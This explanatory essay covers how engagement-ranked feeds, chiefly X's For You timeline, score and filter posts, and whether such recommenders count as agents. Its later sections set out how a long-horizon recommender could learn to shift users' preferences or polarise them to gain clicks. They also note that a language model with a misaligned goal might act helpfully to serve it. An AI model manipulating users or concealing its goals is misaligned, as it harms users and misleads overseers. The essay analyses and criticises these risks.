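# Engagement-Optimising Recommendation Algorithms as Agents: Unintended Objectives and How They Are Adjusted

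## How a feed or video recommender decides what to show

A recommender selects and orders posts or videos for each user. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook and Instagram, TikTok's For You page, YouTube's home page and the For You timeline on X, formerly Twitter. Amazon deployed the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix followed with films in 2000. Social media companies adopted the method late. In 2010 Facebook still ordered its feed with a short formula that its engineers wrote by hand. Twitter introduced a ranked feed only in 2016, the year ByteDance launched TikTok with the recommender at the centre of the product.

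Companies want these systems to bring in advertising revenue, keep users content and coming back, and perhaps serve some civic purpose. These goals give little guidance to a computer that has to choose, in a fraction of a second, which post to show one person. So the companies rank for engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company wants. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that engagement is attractive because it gives the company feedback on every post it shows, while nobody has a good way to measure the long-term effect of one ranking decision.

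People who worry about recommenders make three claims, often together: that the systems optimise a poor proxy, that they have an incentive to change their users, and that deployed systems have learned to do so. Each claim needs its own evidence, and each depends on how the systems work.

### Gathering candidates

X offers the most complete public view of a working feed. PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* reported that X's engineers released code for the For You timeline on 20 January 2026. They have added to it since.

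When someone opens the timeline, the recommender first cuts millions of posts down to a set small enough to examine. X's January documentation describes two sources for this set. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the person follows. Phoenix searches everyone else's posts. It turns the user's history of engagement into a long list of numbers, does the same for each post, and returns the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely. This search is deliberately crude because it only has to find plausible posts, which the next step puts in order. On most platforms, it leaves a few hundred candidates. At X it leaves a few thousand, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code.

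### Predicting reactions

For each candidate, a second model then estimates how likely the user is to react in each of several ways. X listed fifteen reactions in January. Eleven are broadly positive: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, lingering on the post and following its author. The other four are negative: marking the post "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post.

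The model that makes these estimates is a transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. It learns from records of who engaged with what, roughly by working out how similar people responded to similar posts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates data on more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, the predictions are poor guides to any one person, though they are useful in aggregate. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they see, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

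X wrote in January that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature here is an input that an engineer has chosen and defined, such as a count of how often this user has liked this author. X's statement applies to the inputs to its predictions, not to how it uses the predictions afterwards. The same document lists ten filters that run before scoring, two that run after it, and a penalty for authors who appear repeatedly.

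### Combining the predictions into one score

Fifteen probabilities do not put posts in order. For that the company needs a single number, and X calculates it as a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of reaction × predicted probability of reaction)

Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" had the same core. Take two posts and only two reactions:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like weighs 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both weigh 1 |
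|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

B scores much higher than A with the heavier reply weight, but A scores higher when the weights are equal. B overtakes A once a reply weighs more than 1.5 times as much as a like, even if the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same. The weights are therefore a large part of the system's objective, the quantity it is designed to increase. The weights and the learned predictions together determine the policy, the rule that uses data about a user to choose items.

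The January release therefore had a serious gap. X published the formula and the list of reactions but not the values of the weights, and researchers called the release a redacted version (Çelebi, 2026, *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version*). An update in May added a small trained model that outsiders could run but still omitted the formula's weights. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Aras found that sixteen of the May files relied on a module that X had left out, so the central part of the code would not compile.

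X released its working weights on 13 August 2026. Writing for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, set out the main ones:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
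| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will react to a post, not the number of reactions it has already received. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. Reports are more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would barely affect the ranking without a very large weight. The weights also don't rank how bad X thinks each reaction is. If they did, a block would surely weigh more than a mute.

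A reply also weighs ten times as much as a like here, so post B still outscores post A, 0.27 to 0.10. But if the model gives B even a 0.1% chance of being reported, B's score drops by 0.234, to 0.036, well below A's.

The weights change between releases. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with an AI model, tracked the "not interested" weight from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. Two of the changes in that period increased its size by exactly ten per cent, which looks more like manual adjustment than a value learned from data. X also raised the weight of a like to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

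### Filters and hand-written rules

A hand-written rule is a fixed instruction that promotes, demotes or blocks items regardless of their learned scores. Before scoring, X uses some of these rules to drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts containing muted words. After ranking, it uses others to remove spam, gore and deleted posts. JOPR found that X picks fifty posts and shows thirty-five because it expects the later checks to remove some. A post from a stranger goes through 26 more of these checks than a post from an account the user follows.

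The recommender makes several adjustments between computing the sum and setting the final order, and staff set these by hand too. X multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. X can also raise one post from a small account to around fifteenth place, so that new authors have some chance of an audience. These adjustments involve a good deal of human judgement, mostly about broad classes of post, despite the talk of removing heuristics.

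A change at X shows why staff go back to such measures. In July 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a boost for posts from "mutuals", people who follow each other. He explained, "We noticed this data was missing from the algo" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*). Friends had been appearing less often in people's replies, and the reply section had come to feel like a battleground among strangers. X had left relevance to a model that learns from behaviour, and its staff did not want the result. To fix it, they raised the reply weight for original posts by mutuals from 5 to 20.

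All these steps change how many people see a post. Amplification is the extra exposure that content gets from ranking, compared with a stated baseline. If 3,000 people see a post in a ranked feed and 1,000 would have seen it in a chronological one, the ranking has amplified it threefold. Compared with a feed sorted by likes alone, the same ranking might have reduced the post's audience, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret an amplification figure.

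### Logging and retraining

The platform records what the user does with each item in the feed and trains the next version of the model on those records. Engineers have to decide which actions to count. According to Antipov, X uses a negative reaction for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, so a group that shares a link to a post in a chat and reports it en masse should have little effect on the post's ranking.

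The data are biased in two ways. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of their taste than a click on the sixth, and engineers have to correct for that. The platform also learns only how people responded to what it showed them, not how they would have responded to the rest, so each ranking shapes the data used for later ones. Platforms reduce this second bias, though they can't eliminate it, by exploring, which means showing some items whose appeal is still uncertain. X's boost for small accounts partly serves this purpose.

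### The launch test

Retraining adjusts the predictions but not the weights used to combine them, the model design or the rules. The company's staff change those in a second, slower loop.

An engineer proposes a change to the system, such as giving replies more weight. The company tries it on a random sample of users, keeps a comparison group on the existing system, and after some days or weeks compares the two groups on the measures it follows, typically time spent, visits and revenue. If the new version does better, and no measure the company watches for harm gets much worse, the company releases it to everyone and it becomes the baseline for the next test. X's code supports such experiments. Some settings of the small-account lift differ between experimental groups, and JOPR found a mechanism that sorts each pairing of post and viewer into one of a hundred fixed buckets, so that X can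 withhold a set share of posts, currently zero, for an experiment.

A long run of launch tests is a process of optimisation in which people select the winning variants, even if no one understands why they won. If a change raises time spent by making users anxious, and the dashboard does not measure anxiety, the change will pass. The tests also miss how creators respond, because a trial on one per cent of users barely alters what creators gain from one kind of post over another. Creators therefore respond only after the full launch.

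### Myopic and long-horizon recommenders

A myopic recommender ranks by the expected response to the next item or screen only. A long-horizon recommender aims to increase engagement summed over many later steps. Write r₀ for engagement with the next item, r₁ for engagement with the one after, and so on. The myopic system picks the item with the highest expected r₀. The long-horizon system picks the one with the highest expected value of

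r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later engagement counts.

Suppose one video would hold a viewer for five minutes, after which they would close the app. Another would hold them for three minutes, and they would then watch two more videos of the same length. The myopic recommender plays the first video. A long-horizon recommender, with γ close to 1, plays the second because its discounted total is nearly nine minutes. The long-horizon recommender's score for a video includes the video's effect on the viewer's later behaviour, which is why this distinction matters so much to the argument about changing users. Developers usually build such systems with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to train a system to increase a total of future rewards. YouTube is among the platforms that have used it in production.

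X's published formula is myopic. It scores each post by the viewer's predicted reactions to that post, and the model cannot compare candidates when scoring them. The formula does reward following an author, which has lasting effects, but only because a person set the weight for a follow at 4.

However, launch tests can select a recommender for its longer-term effects, even if its model optimises only for the next post. A month-long trial that counts how many people come back favours the variant that brings more of them back.

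### Why a proxy comes apart from its target

People tend to click on things that interest them, so ranking by engagement serves them better than ranking at random. But a ranking shows only the items with the most extreme scores, and this selection causes problems.

Suppose a post's score is the sum of how much the user will value it and everything else that draws a reaction, such as a misleading thumbnail or an insult. Suppose also that these two parts are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. The highest-scoring of ten posts will then be, on average, about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each part. The highest-scoring of a thousand will be about 2.3 above on each. The user still gets a more valuable post, but half of the gain in score doesn't reflect value to the user, and that amount grows as the recommender chooses from more posts.

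In that simple case, the proxy only delivers less value than expected. It can do damage when the other causes of reactions reach greater extremes than value does, because bait then fills the top of the ranking. It can also fail when reactions track value for ordinary posts but not for unusual ones. And creators learn what ranks well and make more of it, which weakens a link that may have been sound when engineers first measured it. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

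According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, then switched to expected watch time after clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. The essay also says that advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus persist because so few people click on any advertisement that a 0.1% click rate from morbidly curious viewers counts as a success, and the data don't record everyone else's disgust.

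X had the same problem with replies. Its formula gives a lot of weight to a predicted reply, and some people write posts just to get replies. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and wrote in its description of the reply label that predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's rank. Mick could not confirm that the change is live, because the last switch for it is not in the public code.

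## Theory: what would make a recommender an agent

A badly chosen proxy can do harm without an agent behind it. A league table that ranks schools by exam results has much the same fault as a feed that ranks posts by replies, but nobody considers the table an agent. Calling a recommender an agent adds a claim, roughly that it picks posts because of the results they bring and would pick others if those results changed.

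Researchers have not agreed on what an AI agent is. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a strict definition from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in which an agent performs complex, consequential, goal-directed actions across several domains with little outside control. A feed recommender does one job inside one app, so it would fit that definition poorly whatever it had learned. Narrower tests, based only on whether a system pursues a goal, are more useful here.

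The answer also depends on what people mean by "the recommender". There are four main candidates:

- a frozen ranker, meaning a trained model whose parameters no longer change, plus the fixed formula that turns its predictions into an order
- a retrained ranker, meaning the same model plus the process that logs reactions and updates it
- a long-horizon recommender
- the company, with its launch tests and the people who run them

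### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people can predict what a thing will do in more than one way. They take the physical stance when they work from its materials and the laws of physics, and the intentional stance when they treat it as a rational agent that will act on its beliefs and desires. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he called it "pointless and herculean" to predict a chess computer's moves from physics. People mostly use the physical stance on a computer when something stops it from working, such as being unplugged.

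On a loose reading, this makes everything an agent, since someone can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, Dennett answered by counting only systems whose behaviour people cannot predict reliably and in volume without the intentional stance. This excludes the lectern, because physics predicts its behaviour just as well. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, added that talk of goals should unify behaviour that has nothing else in common. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different cues, and a physiological account would not show what they share. A thermostat does not meet this condition, because it only closes one switch in response to one reading.

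An outsider can't compute the order of X's feed from the model's parameters, but can predict a fair amount by assuming that the feed favours posts likely to draw replies and shares. Even the frozen ranker therefore looks like an agent from outside. An engineer at X can do better by taking what Dennett called the design stance, which means predicting a system from what its makers built it to do. The engineer can run the model's predictions, apply the weights and get the exact order, and attributing goals to the ranker would add nothing. No such formula exists for the company, so anyone who wants to guess what X will change next has to ask what its managers want.

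Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by its responses to inputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal, with some rate of mistakes. The observer starts with even odds between the two, watches what the system does, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

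G is the probability of the observed behaviour under the goal descriptions, and D is its probability under the device descriptions. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals.

Their formulas also apply to a toy recommender that chooses between two videos ten times and always picks the one the viewer will watch for longer. Suppose the observer considers only one goal, watch time, and has no idea in advance how often the system errs. G is then 1/11. If the ten choices came in ten different situations, a device description needs a separate rule for each, and the observer has no grounds for expecting any of those rules. D is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, and the probability of an agent is about 99%. If the same situation came up ten times, one rule covers all ten choices, D is also 1/11, and the probability stays at 50%.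 The calculation illustrates Bennett's point about unity. It also fits Orseau and colleagues' view of the thermostat as a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

A frozen ranker resembles another of their examples, the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network only reacts to the current board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of it than a list of its parameters. The result depends on which descriptions the observer considers. If an engineer adds "sort by X's formula" to the list of devices, the odds that the frozen ranker is an agent rather than a device move back towards even.

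Describing a recommender as having a goal is most useful when it optimises over a long horizon. Suppose it repeatedly recommends three-minute videos instead of five-minute ones, and the shorter videos lead to more viewing afterwards. The goal of increasing later engagement then explains choices that would otherwise look like mistakes.

### Changing the world to see what adapts

A method that looks only at behaviour can mistake a lucky result for evidence of agency. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an agent as something that would adapt its policy if its actions began to have different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. The rock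 does not meet this definition because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will switch to going left. The test includes the chance to learn because no system can adapt to a change it can't detect.

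On this definition, a thermostat by itself isn't an agent, but a thermostat together with the process that created it is. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat doesn't adapt, because it will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it do adapt together.

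Training shapes a learned policy, much as designers shape a system they build by hand. If the environment changed, most policies produced by reinforcement learning would adapt only if someone retrained them in it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but usually not the frozen policy it produces.

Suppose people on a platform stop replying to insults and start replying to questions. A frozen ranker keeps predicting replies to insults and puts them at the top, while a ranker retrained on the new logs moves the questions up. The company can adapt in more ways, since its staff can change the weights, the rules or the product itself. A long-horizon recommender passes the test while its training continues but fails once someone freezes it, even though it has learned to take future engagement into account. Kenton and colleagues take this result to show that simple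 agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

X's model complicates this because it takes each user's history as an input. If someone stops replying to insults, their history changes, and even a frozen model may rank posts differently for them. The rule that turns histories into rankings hasn't changed, so strictly speaking the policy hasn't adapted. But an investigator who studied only that person's feed would see behaviour much like adaptation, at least to the kinds of change that appeared in the training data. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables an investigator includes.

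It is also unclear what goal a ranker like X's would have. Training corrects the model for inaccurate predictions, not for low engagement, and a fixed formula then sorts the posts. Neither part alone aims to raise engagement. Kenton and colleagues analysed a similar reinforcement learning design, called actor-critic, in which a critic estimates the reward from each action and an actor chooses actions using those estimates. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent, instead of the pair, will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. By the same reasoning, an accurate predictor and a sorting rule can pursue engagement together.

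The method can also separate a goal from a means to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Similarly, if advertisers stopped paying for clicks, launch tests that track revenue would stop favouring clicks, but retraining would still favour them because it learns from clicks. The retrained ranker and the company can therefore both be agents with different objectives. An investigator who left revenue out of the model would mistake clicks for the company's final goal.

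Kenton and colleagues also used this reasoning to ask whether a recommender adapts to the way it changes its users' opinions.

### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The definition applies to a whole system, without first dividing it into an agent and its surroundings. Builders on a construction site qualify, because if someone removes a wall overnight, they put up another. Billiard balls don't, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley does qualify, so the class is much broader than agents.

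Flint's example of an AI system that doesn't qualify is a feed-forward network that identifies faces. It turns an input into an output and has no tendency to correct anything. A frozen ranker on its own is similar, because if someone corrupts its parameters, it will keep ranking badly. Retraining on new logs can repair at least some of the damage, and if the company bans the most popular kind of video, the retrained ranker will find the next most popular. The company can recover from a wider range of problems, including a failed launch or the loss of a few engineers.

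A frozen long-horizon recommender qualifies more easily under this approach than under Kenton's. Flint counts a robot with a fixed program as part of an optimising system if it carries a vase to the right place despite obstacles. A frozen policy does something comparable if it detects that a viewer is losing interest and reliably wins them back, with the viewer corresponding to the vase. The target need not be a single end point. Flint allows for a person trying to make money, for whom more is always better, and engagement is similarly open-ended. All such systems are limited in what they can recover from. If a feed annoys people enough, they leave, and retraining on the remaining logs will not bring them back.

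A small change can give some optimising systems a new target, a property Flint called retargetability. Changing a few memory registers in the vase-moving robot makes it put the vase somewhere else, while changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells. A retrained ranker is more like the robot, because much of its target is in a short list of weights, and X can change one with a line of code. The company is harder to retarget because its objective depends on budgets, bonuses, habits and investors' expectations, and no single edit changes them all.

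### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Kenton's test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of degree. It measures how much assuming that a system pursues a particular goal improves predictions of its choices, compared with guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal. For every level of success at that goal, it finds the policy that reaches the level while being as random as possible in other respects, which avoids assuming anything except competence. It then takes whichever of these policies, π*, best predicts the actual choices. For one choice among n options, the score is the average value of

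log π*(choice) − log(1/n)

A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always heads for it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be accidental. Having more options allows for stronger evidence, so a recommender that always picked the best of a thousand posts would score 6.9.

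Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to three, and the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. Adding a fourth square raised it slightly, to 18.9. Likewise, if nearly every video on a platform holds people's attention, high watch time is weak evidence that the recommender aims at watch time.

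The measure also works without a precisely specified goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a recommender is influencing users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. That person can search a class of goals for the best fit.

The score is seriously limited because it depends on what the investigator chooses to measure. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some goal will always fit them. An investigator would therefore learn almost nothing by finding that X's ranker is highly directed towards the engagement that X itself predicts. The investigator has to look at what users do afterwards and be able to run different policies on them, which in practice means working at the platform. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments only on small grids.

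A frozen policy can score well on this measure, since the score doesn't depend on whether the policy would adapt. Other graded tests are stricter. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes a scale from Chiappetta and Mahari that rates purpose, giving 0 to purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal and 4 to self-directed agency that lasts across contexts. A frozen ranker would probably get a 0 for purpose, whatever its score on the grid-world measure.

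| | Dennett; Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Flint | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen ranker | Borderline; a formula predicts it as well | Usually no | Not on its own | Can score well |
| Retrained ranker | Yes, if its goal predicts how it changes | Yes, together with its sorting rule | Yes, with its users | Can score well |
| Long-horizon recommender | A stronger case, since later engagement explains its choices | Yes in training, usually no once frozen | Yes, if it can win back a bored viewer | Can score well for later engagement |
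| Company with launch tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too complex to compute |

Answers to whether a recommender is an agent differ mostly for systems with frozen parameters. Many disputes about whether a feed is an agent are probably about whether to count its training as part of the system.

### Three meanings of "an objective the designers did not intend"

People who say that a recommender has an unintended objective may mean that the company chose a bad objective and the system optimises it as specified. For example, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, which filled the site with clickbait. To show that this has happened, a researcher needs the objective, from code or company documents, and a separate measure of what the company wanted, such as a survey asking viewers whether they were glad they watched. The objective should rise while the survey answers stall or get worse. A recommender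 does not have to be an agent to have this fault, because a hand-written formula can have it too.

They may instead mean a side effect that nobody rewarded. Some Netflix users complained that the service seemed to choose thumbnails by race, because it showed Black users a picture of two minor Black characters from a film. Netflix answered that it doesn't ask about race. Narayanan points out in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the complaint and the answer can both be true. Viewing history partly reflects race, so a system that personalises by viewing history can end up personalising by race.

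An experiment can show that a recommender causes an effect by changing the ranking and finding that the effect changes too. Showing that the effect is only a side effect takes a further step. Kenton and colleagues distinguish incidental influence from influence that a system adapts to maintain. Netflix could fix the thumbnails for a sample of films and check whether the retrained system found another way to match films to viewers by race. If it did, the matching was probably helping to raise clicks, so training for clicks favoured it even though nobody had asked for it.

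Launch tests can't detect some side effects. If a feed damages democracy, the damage affects people in both the test group and the comparison group, as well as people who never use the platform. The two groups need not differ, so the company's tests can't select for or against the damage.

The most demanding claim is that training gave the model a goal of its own, which it pursues even where that no longer serves the training objective. For example, a long-horizon recommender might be trained on people who watch more in total when they open the app late at night. It may have learned to raise total viewing or to encourage late-night use, since both lead to the same choices on the training data. To tell which it learned, engineers would have to freeze the policy and test it on people, real or simulated, for whom late-night use reduces total viewing. If it still encouraged late-night use, and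 found new ways to do so when they blocked the old ones, that would be good evidence of an acquired goal, whereas a single bad habit carried over from training would not.

MacDermott and colleagues describe this difference as one between "true" goals, which still predict behaviour when conditions change, and spurious ones, which fit only the conditions already observed. They left the problem of telling the two apart to future work, but they proved a result that shows why ordinary behaviour isn't enough to do it. If a system's choices affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system will look at least as directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. A recommender that affects next month's viewing only through people's habits would therefore look as if changing those habits were a goal in itself. Similarly, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation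 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a language model with a misaligned goal may still behave helpfully because helpful behaviour serves that goal.

X's ranker has less scope to acquire a goal because the model only supplies predictions. If the model keeps overrating one kind of post, the simplest explanation is a prediction error.

Engineers could also look for a goal inside the model. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed models from their activations, the internal signals a model produces as it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubted that this would work. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's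 method, since networks with very different weights can do the same job and still produce recognisable activations. It does suggest that engineers shouldn't expect to identify a recommender's goal from its weights alone.

### Objections to calling recommenders agents

Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument is more general. They say that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Part of their case is about how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it may or may not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Similarly, a recommender that increases watch time may be directed towards watch time, visits, or watch time among people who see advertisements, and its ordinary behaviour may fit all three. They also imagine two mice,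 each trying to guess what the other will do, and show that the standard diagrams then become intractable. This problem also arises in practice, because many creators on platforms try to guess what the ranking will reward.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less persuasive. They argue that the measure is too permissive because, where there is no cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that their score is zero for any goal a system can't affect, which is a sensible result in that case. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions and apply the measures where they fit.

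Their argument counts against simply saying that a recommender "has" a goal, but much less against predictions about what would happen if something changed. Dennett raised a similar objection to his own view, as *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* recounts. He imagined a Martian scientist who could predict human beings from physics alone and so had no need to attribute beliefs and desires to them. The same Martian would still find that a retrained ranker moves questions up the feed when people start replying to them, whether or not it called this a goal.

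Narayanan objects that many effects blamed on algorithms emerge from the interaction of users, creators and design, much as traffic jams emerge from drivers and roads. On Twitter, for example, users' negativity and an algorithm that rewards it reinforce each other. The results of such interactions can be hard to foresee. In his simulation of a social network, making users 10% less likely to see a post barely changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach to about a tenth. He concludes that engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms.

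If he is right, a harmful pattern on a platform is poor evidence that the recommender was aiming at it. That weakens many popular arguments, especially those that infer an algorithm's goal directly from what its feed shows. But the recommender could still be an agent. Market prices also emerge from the choices of many buyers and sellers, and a firm in the market can still adjust its own price in pursuit of profit. The way to find out whether a recommender adjusts in a comparable way is to change how users respond and see what it does.

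The company has the best claim of the four to being an agent, and one could object that the recommender is only its tool. The company passes every applicable test and can change the objective, as X did when it raised the reply weight for mutuals. But the line between company and software is not entirely clear, because platforms use algorithms called contextual bandits to automate some of their launch tests and adjust the system according to the results. Part of the company's adaptation is therefore a learned process.

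Flint would probably reject the search for one real agent. Flint asks whether the whole system optimises, rather than which part does. A person trying to make money would fail without a liver, but it would be odd to say that the liver is trying to make money. For a regulator, though, the distinction between the ranker and the company matters. If a regulator forces a platform to lower one weight, the retrained ranker will optimise the new formula, but the company may win back the lost engagement with another change that does well in its tests. To prevent that, the regulator would have to change what the tests measure or how long they run. Facebook found that sending people more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so the length of the test would have determined which design was chosen.

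## Theory: when an engagement objective rewards changing the user

A recommender can increase engagement by finding posts that people already like or by changing what they like. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". Researchers now call this user tampering, which means changing a user's opinions or tastes through recommendations because the change raises later engagement.

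### Russell's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Companies reward the recommender for clicks.
2. Predictable users click more, because the recommender can pick items they are likely to click on.
3. Recommendations can make users more predictable.
4. The recommender learns to do this, because it learns whatever raises its reward.

Russell went on to blame such algorithms for a resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. That claim needs much more support than the four premises provide, because all four could be true even if the effect were too small to matter.

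The argument assumes that the algorithm is rewarded for clicks. Most platforms now reward a mixture of reactions or watch time, but the argument works for any measure of engagement.

A recommender gets more clicks from a user with strong tastes that it can identify. Suppose a user wants football on half of days and cooking on the rest, and clicks on 60% of posts about the day's topic and 10% of posts about the other. A recommender that can't detect which day it is gets clicks on 35% of the posts it shows. If the user came to want football every day, it would get 60%, even though the user likes football no more than before. Predictability alone isn't enough, because someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable too. Russell also claims that people with extreme political views are more predictable. This is one way a user's tastes could become easier to identify, but the argument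 doesn't depend on it.

Some evidence suggests that what people see on a feed changes them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites research in which people who had seen a fake news story rated it as more accurate afterwards. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) cites studies in which heavy exposure to posts from the opposing political side hardened people's views. Neither finding shows that the change makes it easier to recommend content to people.

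Whether a recommender would learn to exploit such changes depends on what kind of recommender it is. In the book, Russell wrote of algorithms that maximise click-through. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes a more specific claim he made in a 2019 discussion: "Reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to maximize the reward." He meant that the system would change the user's mind. This claim, limited to reinforcement learning, is much easier to defend, as a small example shows.

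### A detour that pays over ten recommendations

Suppose a user clicks on agreeable posts (from their own political side) with probability 0.4 and on hostile posts (from the other side) with probability 0.1. Suppose also that seeing three hostile posts makes the user more partisan and raises their probability of clicking on agreeable posts to 0.7. The 0.4 and 0.1 match one of Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users, but the increase to 0.7 is invented.

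Over ten recommendations, showing only agreeable posts gets 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 clicks on average. Showing three hostile posts and then seven agreeable ones gets 3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.2. The three hostile posts get 0.9 fewer clicks in total than agreeable posts would have, but each later post gets 0.3 more.

| Number of recommendations | Clicks from agreeable posts only | Clicks with three hostile posts first |
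|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 19.2 |

The detour therefore yields more clicks only if the user stays for more than six recommendations. A myopic recommender never takes it, however long the user stays, because at every step it compares 0.4 with 0.1 and picks the agreeable post. A long-horizon recommender might not take it either if it discounts later clicks heavily. Over ten recommendations, it takes the detour only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.84.

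The result also depends on whether users tolerate the hostile posts. If each one makes one user in ten close the app, the detour yields only about 3.8 clicks on average, and the recommender gets more clicks without it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) claims that systems trained over a long horizon have direct incentives to shift users' preferences so that the users are easier to satisfy. The example above supports this claim.

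### Whether present systems could find the effect

In his 2021 blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described, but he was surprised by the claim that existing systems already did. He thought that making people more predictable was hard, so any gain from it would be indistinguishable from noise, or negligible compared with the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. He thus objected to the last two premises.

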